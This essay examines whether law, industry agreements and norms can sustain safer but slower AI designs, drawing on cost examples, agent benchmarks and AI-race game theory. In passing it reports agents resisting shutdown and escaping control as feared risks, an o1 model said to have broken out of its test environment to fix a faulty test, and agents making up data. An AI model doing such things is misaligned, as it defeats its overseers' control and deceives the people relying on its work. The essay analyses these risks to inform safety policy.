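# Arguments that law, industry agreements and professional norms can sustain safer but costlier AI designs

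## What is the argument that rules and norms can keep safer AI designs in use?

The leading AI companies are building agents, which are AI systems that plan and take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some researchers think this is a needlessly dangerous way to build powerful AI, and have proposed designs that act less on their own. Those designs will probably perform worse than an unrestricted agent, at least on some kinds of work, so market competition alone may lead companies to drop them. Some people reply that law, agreements between companies or the professional norms of AI researchers and engineers can keep these designs in use.

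### Three designs that act less

Much of the recent case against agents comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They say a system has more agency the more strongly it pursues goals, the more it knows, the better it reasons, and the wider the range of actions open to it, which they call its "affordances". They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

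Developers do not know how to specify a goal precisely enough to stop a capable system from satisfying its wording while missing its purpose. Almost any goal also gives a system some reason to gain control over its surroundings and to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once switched off. A weak agent with these tendencies is a nuisance, but Bengio and colleagues fear that a very capable one could permanently escape human control. If they are right about the causes of the danger, weakening any one of them should reduce it, and the three designs weaken different ones.

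Tool AI is the loosest of the three ideas. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and is alarmed only by systems that are high on all three. Tool AI works under human direction and lacks at least one of them. For example, a chat assistant can draft a letter of complaint, but the user decides whether to send it. Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that most current AI systems "sit there until you ask them to do something". The definition also covers some systems that act more independently. A self-driving car makes its own decisions, but Aguirre counts it among the safer systems because it can only drive. The same goes for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Tool AI can still be dangerous, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, whereas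 he compares systems high on all three traits to a pet tiger.

Scientist AI, Bengio's own proposal, is a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals. If a doctor entered a patient's symptoms and test results and asked what could be causing them, it would return several possible explanations with a probability for each. It would not order further tests, and its training would not reward answers for pleasing the doctor. The design has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, and both represent uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use it for research, and they also want it to serve as a safeguard on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people.

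Proponents of Scientist AI concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. So the design's safety depends on how people run the system as well as how they train it.

Bounded AI may be an agent, but its developers fix its permitted actions, its scope or its running time in advance. For example, a program that books train tickets may be allowed to search timetables and spend up to a set sum on one journey, and be required to stop after ten minutes. Within those limits, it picks the route and pays without asking anyone. Bengio and colleagues list similar ways to restrain an agent, such as confining its knowledge to one field, reducing the actions it can take, or limiting how far ahead it can plan. The categories overlap, since the booking program is also narrow enough to count as a tool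 on Aguirre's definition. A bounded agent is distinct because it acts on its own and the protection comes from the limits placed on it.

### The alignment tax, and two ways of dealing with it

Each of these designs is likely to carry a performance penalty, a loss in capability, speed or money compared with the best unrestricted system. For example, a system that waits for a person can go no faster than the person. Writers on AI safety have an older and broader term, the alignment tax, for the extra cost of building an AI system that reliably tries to do what people want of it, compared with building one that does not. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the first recorded use was in an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and described the tax as "that cost that I incur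 if I insist on alignment".

Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, added development work and expense, and delay. Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If it must produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%. Leike roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model it was built from. The delay from alignment training was about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike's team later cut a similar process to three months by reusing data and code.

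These figures are a poor guide to how much performance would be lost by building a tool or a bounded agent instead. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with further training, and customers mostly preferred it, so its performance tax was negative on many tasks. Taking away a system's freedom to act is a different kind of change from training it further. The performance penalty of a safer design is best thought of as one part of the alignment tax, and the early measurements hardly covered that part.

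LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site about AI and reasoning, describes two extremes of the alignment tax, which is what developers lose by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. With no tax, they have no reason to build an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, the aligned system is useless, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. Arguments about rules matter between these extremes, where the safer system is useful but sellers would gain more from the less safe one.

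According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano divided the possible responses into finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it. Reducing it is technical work, in which researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or make the existing kinds easier to align. Paying it depends on willingness. Someone may persuade a single company to accept the cost, or a group of companies or countries may coordinate to accept it together.

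Law, industry agreements and professional norms are ways to get developers to accept the extra cost of safer AI designs, rather than ways to reduce it. In the case of law, the legislature supplies the will, since a company may obey a statute without wanting to bear the cost. Accepting the cost and reducing it also help each other, since rules are easier to impose when the cost of following them is small. Bengio and colleagues hope that if people can get many of the benefits of AI safely, governments will find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous kinds.

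### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The design is safer. A tool, a Scientist AI or a bounded agent is less likely to cause serious harm than an unrestricted agent doing the same work.
2. It carries a performance penalty. Buyers or developers who choose it give up something they value.
3. Competitors will not pay the penalty alone. A company that adopts the safer design while its rivals do not will lose business to them, or expects to.
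4. A rule or norm can make enough of them pay.
5. The rule or norm can hold for as long as it is needed.

If all five premises are true, law, agreements or norms can keep the safer design in use even though it costs more. If the first is false, a rule might work as its drafters intended and still protect no one. If the second is false, companies would choose the safer design for ordinary commercial reasons, without a rule.

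Some people who have sold AI systems support the third premise. Leike wrote that companies in a highly competitive market cannot take on significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them, and that even a 10% performance tax might be too much. Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems, and they conclude that global coordination is the only solution. This conclusion, if correct, establishes that coordination is needed, but the fourth premise makes the further claim that it is achievable.

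What counts as "enough" in that premise also depends on the aim. A rule that covers one large market might be enough to keep a safer design on sale, with customers and investment. But if the aim is to prevent a disaster that a single uncontrolled agent could cause anywhere, the rule has to cover nearly everyone able to build such an agent.

Different writers defend different versions of the argument, and each version depends on assumptions that its author may not spell out. One is about who would notice a breach and what they could do about it. Aguirre, for instance, relies on the fact that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, which gives governments somewhere to check. Another is about how large a penalty companies, customers and voters will accept before they evade the rule or repeal it. Leike's 10% is one reference point, but it describes a company whose rivals don't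 face the penalty, and a company might accept far more if all its rivals faced the same one.

The final assumption is that restrictions will hold long enough for researchers to make capable agents trustworthy. A restriction that works for three years is very valuable if that is all the time they need, but much less so if they need thirty. Aguirre expects limits on computing power to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and defends them partly as a way to gain time. Nobody knows how long it will take to show that a powerful agent is controllable, so nobody knows how much time is enough.

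### What a rule can bind

People who want to restrict AI often want different restrictions. A rule can limit how a system is designed, how capable it is or how fast the whole field advances. Only a rule on design specifically protects tools, Scientist AI or bounded agents.

Aguirre's proposed safe harbour, a lighter legal burden for systems that meet stated conditions, is an example of a rule on design. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. A developer whose system was passive, meaning largely incapable of independent action, would be liable only if at fault, which is the more usual standard. This would make agents more expensive to be responsible for without forbidding them. A design mandate would go further and require, say, that a person approve each payment before an AI system transfers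 the money.

One American bill contains both a capability rule and a pace rule. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled it on 23 September 2026, according to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the capability rule would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The pace rule would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke either rule could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

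Neither part of the bill favours a safer design over a riskier one. As the summary words it, the ban would seem to cover a Scientist AI that outdid human scientists across many fields, even though it pursued no goals, but not an unrestricted agent of modest ability. The pause would stop work on both advanced tools and advanced agents, and developers could return to agents afterwards if the new regulator's rules allowed it. Public support for a pause is therefore weak evidence that a rule on design would pass or last.

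A rule that limits what AI systems can do may still affect how they are designed. Aguirre also wants a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system, and expects it to change developers' design choices as well as restrict capability. Systems assembled from smaller parts that people can inspect take more engineering effort than one enormous neural network, and developers have little reason to make that effort while they can add computation instead. If a cap prevented them from adding more, the more transparent design might become the practical one.

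## How much performance does a safer design give up?

The performance penalty depends on the task and on what the design stops the system from doing, so no single figure applies to every case. The most obvious source is human time. If a person must approve each step, the system waits while they read and decide, and someone has to pay them.

A system that cannot act also gets less information. An agent that writes a program can run it, read any error message and try again. A tool that only suggests code has to wait for someone to run it and report what happened, or else plan the whole job by guessing what would happen.

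Checking also takes computation, so a second model that reviews each action, like the safeguard Bengio and colleagues propose, costs money to run. Finally, many buyers want to hand a job over completely, and they will pay less for a system that needs them present while it works, however good its suggestions are.

### A 60-step task

Human time is the easiest of these drawbacks to quantify. Suppose a task takes 60 steps, such as matching a month's invoices to payments. An agent does all 60, and then a person spends 10 minutes checking the result. A tool does the same steps at the same speed, but a person spends one minute approving each of them and does no final check. If each step takes the machine *t* minutes, the job takes 60*t* + 10 minutes with the agent and 60*t* + 60 with the tool.

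| Machine time per step | Agent, one final check | Tool, approval of each step | Tool's time ÷ agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 610 minutes | 660 minutes | 1.08 |
| 1 minute | 70 minutes | 120 minutes | 1.7 |
| 6 seconds | 16 minutes | 66 minutes | 4.1 |
| Almost none | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 |

The tool always takes 50 minutes longer than the agent. With a slow machine that is an 8% delay, but with a very fast one the tool takes six times as long. The extra cost is also fixed. If the person costs $1 a minute and the machine costs 10 cents a step, the agent costs $16 and the tool costs $66.

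The ratio can't go above six because the final check takes 10 minutes, a sixth of the time spent on approvals. If checking the finished work properly took an hour, for example because the reviewer had to trace every invoice, the tool would be no slower than the agent. So the penalty is largest when mistakes are easy to spot in the result.

The example also assumes that the agent succeeds. If half its runs failed the final check and had to start again, its average time would double. The tool's time would stay the same if the person approving each step caught errors as they happened. At one minute a step, the agent would then take 140 minutes and the tool 120. At six seconds a step, the agent would take 32 minutes and the tool 66. A fast agent can therefore fail often and still finish first, as long as its failures do no damage. This may hold for a bad spreadsheet, which a clerk can delete,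 but not for a mistaken payment, which the clerk may be unable to recover.

Most of the tool's delay comes from approving harmless steps. If only six of the 60 steps could do harm, a person could approve those and make the final check in 16 minutes. The job would then take at most 1.6 times as long as the agent's.

### Branwen's argument that agents will win

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would outcompete them commercially. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and leaves the driver to choose. In this debate, a tool takes no actions at all. Aguirre's definition is less strict and lets a system act on its own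 if it is narrow enough.

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the slowest remaining part takes up a growing share of the time. If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of trading. As the program improves, the gain from removing the person grows. Eventually the owner may replace the person with an AI system that is faster or cheaper, even if it is worse in many ways.

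People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders, and that players later picked among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Branwen expects buyers to prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse. People want to reach their destination without driving, for example, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

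In the technical half of the argument, Branwen says agents will also be better at thinking, because learning involves choices too. A system that can choose its own data can ask for the examples it is least sure about. Branwen's example is a robot arm learning to grip. A fixed record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system limited to that record would have nothing to learn from, but one that could move the arm could try a promising movement and improve on it. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves of human Go players, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions, and can beat the tool wherever acting helps.

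The proof holds under its assumptions, which include enough data for the agent to learn when not to act. But it doesn't show how large the gap is, and Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can take far more computation to train. Several of the examples are also compatible with the safer designs that people now propose. Some of Branwen's "actions" happen inside a single calculation, such as a neural network focusing on certain parts of its input. A chat assistant that waits for its user does this too. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and Aguirre counts it among the safer systems. The technical argument is therefore strong against a rule that forbids learning by trial and error, but much weaker against a rule that a person must approve what the finished system does in the world.

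*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the bolder claim that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. If this tendency is general, a developer who wants a very capable tool can't rely on training to keep it passive and will need outside limits such as restricted permissions, which have their own drawbacks.

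### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general ability requires a general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of bounded AIs that each do a particular task with limited resources and time. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and a third might test the designs. Together they could cover as much ground as a general agent, and they could also develop new services, because AI research is itself a set of tasks. Drexler expected people to build agents as well, as one kind of product among many.

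This answers much of Branwen's argument. A service can learn by trial and error during development and act at full speed within its task. If six services each handled ten steps of the 60-step job, a person could approve six results instead of 60 steps.

But something still has to decide which services to use and how to respond to unexpected results. If a person does this, every handover again has to wait for a human, and if software does it with no limit on its goal or running time, the whole system is again an agent. Drexler would presumably make coordination another bounded task. That should work when someone can plan the job in advance, but it loses more performance when the plan has to change halfway.

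Products in late 2026 support part of each view. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about its newest public model, reports that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents. Dividing the work evidently helps, as Drexler thought it would, but here a general agent divides it.

### Supervised and autonomous work compared

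Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare AI systems working alone with systems that get human help. The help usually improves the work, but in most of these studies people corrected an agent or took over from it rather than approving every step.

The largest set of real jobs comes from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had previously paid people to do. Expert freelancers graded the results and commented on the failures, and the agents tried again. After one round of comments, the completion rate rose from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. Some of the gain may come from having a second try. Upwork also has a commercial interest in showing that freelancers add value.

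In Yi and colleagues' formula, the human help is worth paying for when the job's value is more than *c*/*s*, where *c* is the cost the help adds and *s* is the increase in the chance of success. With GPT-5, *s* was 0.14, so $20 of expert time would be justified for any job worth more than about $143. For jobs worth less, a buyer would do better to let the agent work alone and accept more failures.

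Human help matters most when the agent is weak or the task is hard. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents in a code editor and let a person take over when an agent went wrong. On one class of tasks, the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL, the weaker of the two models, rose from 6.7% to 66.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 44.6 to 12.5. So supervision can save time when it stops an agent from going off course. Letting the agents ask for help achieved little because they rarely asked. On office tasks, *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) found that 20 experts who could use agents as assistants clearly outperformed fully autonomous agents at every difficulty level.

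People don't need to be involved constantly to get much of this benefit. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), researchers varied how many times an agent could fail at a crafting task before it called in an expert. On the harder task, raising the threshold from one failure to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, and the success rate collapsed only at thresholds above three.

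Handing a whole job to AI can slow people down. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 professionals and four agent set-ups on 16 tasks. The agents were at least 88% faster than the people and over 90% cheaper, but did worse work and sometimes made up data. Professionals who used AI to help with parts of their usual work were 24.3% faster, while those who had AI automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and fix the results. The professionals chose their own tools, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and newer agents probably need less fixing.

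These studies measure the quality of work, and a person who improves quality won't necessarily prevent harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that when approval becomes a formality, a system is more autonomous in practice than the owner states in its policy. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject proposals, and testing reviewers with wrong proposals that the system will block before they take effect. In the 60-step example, the 60 minutes of approval improve safety only if the reviewer is still paying attention near the end.

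### What agents can finish alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work agents can complete without help. It uses 240 projects, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis, along with the work that professionals delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

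In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the index's projects. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index does not compare tools with agents, because every system works alone, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that needed interaction with people. We can't tell from the scores whether a professional using Fable 5.2 as a tool would complete nearly all of the projects or would take almost as long as before. The scores measure how often AI reaches a professional standard without human help. That share has risen from one project in 40 to about two in five, although someone still has to check the work to find out which projects meet the standard.

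These projects are also tidier than most jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Where a worker has to keep asking the client for clarification, a person is already involved, so a tool gives up less performance.

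Some of the rise also came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. This improved the results, so the benefits of checking can offset some of the expense of the extra computation. But AI reviewers could not replace the human judges. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. A company that used such a reviewer to approve an agent's actions would save human time but might let many mistakes through.

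The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which is a lot for work with a median price of $200. If computation costs $150 and human time costs $60 an hour, the approvals in the 60-step example would raise the total bill from $160 to $210, or by about a third. That percentage increase grows as computation gets cheaper, which is happening quickly.

### Demand for delegation

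Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in August 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Some of them may not use it regularly, and Meta's other apps have 3.64 billion daily users worldwide. Still, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than those apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

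OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request. OpenAI first offered them to individuals on a $100-a-month plan, partly because they used so much computation, and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. If the $150 budget for a freelance project fell by the same factor, the approvals in the example would make the bill 2.6 times as large, instead of a third larger.

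Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots, at their launch, kept working while the user was away but asked for approval before sensitive actions. This resembles the version of the example in which a person approves only the steps that could do harm. OpenAI evidently thinks customers will tolerate a few interruptions, at least when the agent is about to spend their money. That is some evidence that a modest approval rule would be commercially tolerable, but not that customers would accept a rule covering every step.

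### Which tasks lose most

A safer design gives up little performance when a person would study the output anyway. A doctor who asks for possible diagnoses loses little if the system stops there, because the doctor still has to judge them. The loss is also small when the work is slow, as in laboratory research, where waiting a minute for approval matters little if the experiment takes a week. On work that agents still often get wrong, supervision may not reduce overall performance at all. Aguirre's view that people would lose little by doing without the most autonomous and general systems is most plausible for tasks like these.

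Requiring a person to approve each step gives up a lot of performance on long chains of quick steps whose result is easy to check, and on decisions that have to happen faster than a person can follow. The loss is also large for errands, which people hand off so they don't have to think about them. Few people would approve 60 steps to book an exercise class. A bounded agent avoids much of this loss because it can act within set limits without approval for each step. It loses performance mainly on jobs that turn out to need something outside those limits.

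The gap between tools and agents in time and money is widening, because machines are getting faster and cheaper while human approval takes as long as ever. Human help probably adds less to quality than it used to. On UpBench's engineering jobs, one round of human comments raised GPT-5's completion rate by 21 percentage points but raised Claude Sonnet 4's, which was much higher to begin with, by only four. That pattern did not hold in every field, and the models date from 2025. Measuring the trend properly would mean running each new model on the same tasks with and without supervision.

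## Why would a company not pay the cost alone, and when does a common rule change its choice?

Suppose companies A and B both sell AI systems for office work. Each can sell either a safer design, such as a bounded agent, or an unrestricted agent, which customers prefer. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's listed first.

| | B sells the safer design | B sells the unrestricted agent |
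|---|---|---|
| **A sells the safer design** | 100, 100 | 70, 120 |
| **A sells the unrestricted agent** | 120, 70 | 85, 85 |

If B sells the safer design, A earns 20 more by selling the agent. If B sells the agent, A earns 15 more by doing the same. So A does better with the agent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both sell the agent and earn 85 each, although they would have earned 100 each if both had sold the safer design. The 15 that each loses might be the cost of accidents and insurance, which neither can now recover by taking customers from the other.

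Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to sell the safer design doesn't solve it, because A gains even more from selling the agent if B keeps the promise.

### How large a penalty has to be

A common rule binds both companies and carries a penalty for breaking it. A company that cares only about expected profit will comply if *pF* is at least *G*, where *p* is the probability that the regulator detects cheating, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. In the example, the gain from cheating while the rival complies is 20. If the regulator catches one cheat in four, the penalty must be at least 80, because 0.25 × 80 = 20. If it catches one in 20, the penalty must be at least 400.

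A penalty of 80 also deters a company whose rival is cheating, since the company would then gain only 15 by cheating too. Each company now does best by complying, whatever the other does, so both earn 100. Both are better off with the rule, which is one reason a company might lobby for a restriction on itself.

This calculation assumes that a company caught cheating keeps the extra 20 after paying the penalty. If the regulator confiscates the 20, the necessary penalty falls to 60. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a harsher penalty: a developer caught working unsafely earns nothing from its product that round. In that model, developers divide the market in proportion to their speed. If one of two developers is 50% faster because it skips precautions, it gets 60% of the market instead of half. If we ignore what the precautions cost, a one-in-six chance of being caught would cancel that gain.

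Penalties are also limited, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the regulator could collect only 50 in the original example, it would have to catch at least 40% of cheats.

It is less clear that people in a race respond to penalties this precisely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers as rival developers. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. According to the payoffs listed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, unsafe development earned 1.4 points more per round whatever the other player did, so the risk of a later setback was the only reason to avoid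 it.

Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned comparisons had shown nothing, and their volunteers didn't have lawyers and accountants to advise them, as companies do. But if executives behave at all like these players, a regulator may achieve more by convincing each company that its rivals are complying than by raising the maximum fine.

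### A winner-take-most prize

In the example so far, a company that cheats gains only some extra sales. AI companies may be competing for much more, because the one that gets ahead could end up with most of the market. Suppose that, on top of the profits in the table, one of the two companies will win a prize worth 400. Each has an even chance of winning if both sell the same design, but if only one sells the agent, its chance rises to 70%.

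Cheating on a compliant rival now brings in 100, made up of the original 20 plus 80 from the better odds of winning the prize (0.2 × 400). With a detection probability of 0.25, the penalty needed to deter cheating is 400 instead of 80. The agent needs to be only slightly better than the safer design for this to happen, as long as a small lead has a large effect on who wins. If both companies sell the agent, the odds return to 50%, and neither gains anything from the prize by switching.

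Economists and AI researchers have built more general models of this kind of race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early one, in which each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The number *e* measures the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

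If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. But if two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that are close in skill have more reason to reduce safety.

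*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In this model, making computing power more expensive reduces the danger if safety gets harder so quickly as performance improves that a company doubling its spending on both would end up with a less safe system. The higher price then helps because it makes all companies build less powerful systems, which are easier to keep safe. Otherwise, it mostly reduces safety research.

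In Jensen and colleagues' model, a small subsidy to a somewhat more careful company can increase the danger, because its rivals spend less on safety to keep up. A very large subsidy to one company makes the outcome safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. They found these results by solving many numerical cases, not through a general proof.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each would expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

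### Whether a shared danger is enough to stop a race

A disaster would also hurt the company that caused it, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that this danger could make companies careful without a rule. Suppose a developer that builds superintelligence alone gains *W* if it goes well and loses *D* if it ends in disaster, which happens with probability *p*. If nobody builds it, nobody gains or loses. A developer whose rival is waiting is then better off waiting too if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% is enough.

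Above that threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. The two sides then need reliable information about each other more than they need penalties. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about a race between states, which they call a trust dilemma. Which game the two sides are in depends on how the people in charge value the outcomes. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks this way would accept a much higher risk.

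Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes nearly the opposite, that the size of the disaster makes no difference. Suppose a system costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each company 100. If the system is safe, the first company to deploy receives its full value and the second gets nothing. A company that expects its rival to deploy faces a 20% chance of losing 100 whether it leads or follows, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. It will deploy first if the system's value is above 12.5, since 80% of 12.5 covers the cost of 10. But it can expect an overall profit only if the value is above 37.5. At a value of 20, it leads because its expected loss is 14, compared with 20 if it follows.

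Making the disaster ten times as harmful wouldn't change the threshold of 12.5. Tan's two remedies are a penalty that only the deploying company pays and a guaranteed share of the prize for the company that comes second. In this example, a 40% share would raise the threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two companies combined.

The two arguments differ mainly in what a company expects its rival to do. In Tan's model the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting prevents nothing, whereas in the LessWrong model the rival may wait too, so waiting can avert the disaster. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan notes that their model describes the choice before a race has begun. If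 that is right, a common rule could help a lot just by changing what companies expect of each other, but it would help more before a race than during one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how expectations can hold two firms back without a regulator. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. They race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Both firms can go slowly because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will start racing too. This threat deters them as the penalty *F* would, without a court having to impose it.

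Slow detection weakens the threat of retaliation. In one case Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and at intermediate levels of risk, cooperation fails if the delay is too long. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk comes from a difference between the models. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. A regulator trying to enforce a lasting rule is in a position more like that of Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

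### Gan's model of a race between three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between restraint by one company and a rule for all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and each lab chooses its *research share*, the percentage that goes to capability research.

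The labs share a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. Part of it comes from having a powerful model in use, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If progress slows, the labs spend longer with each dangerous model but know more about how to control it. In Gan's main case, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra time raises it, so delay makes the labs safer.

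A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value at the end of the period. Each month by which a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* = 0.075 measures how sensitive the contest is to speed. A lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

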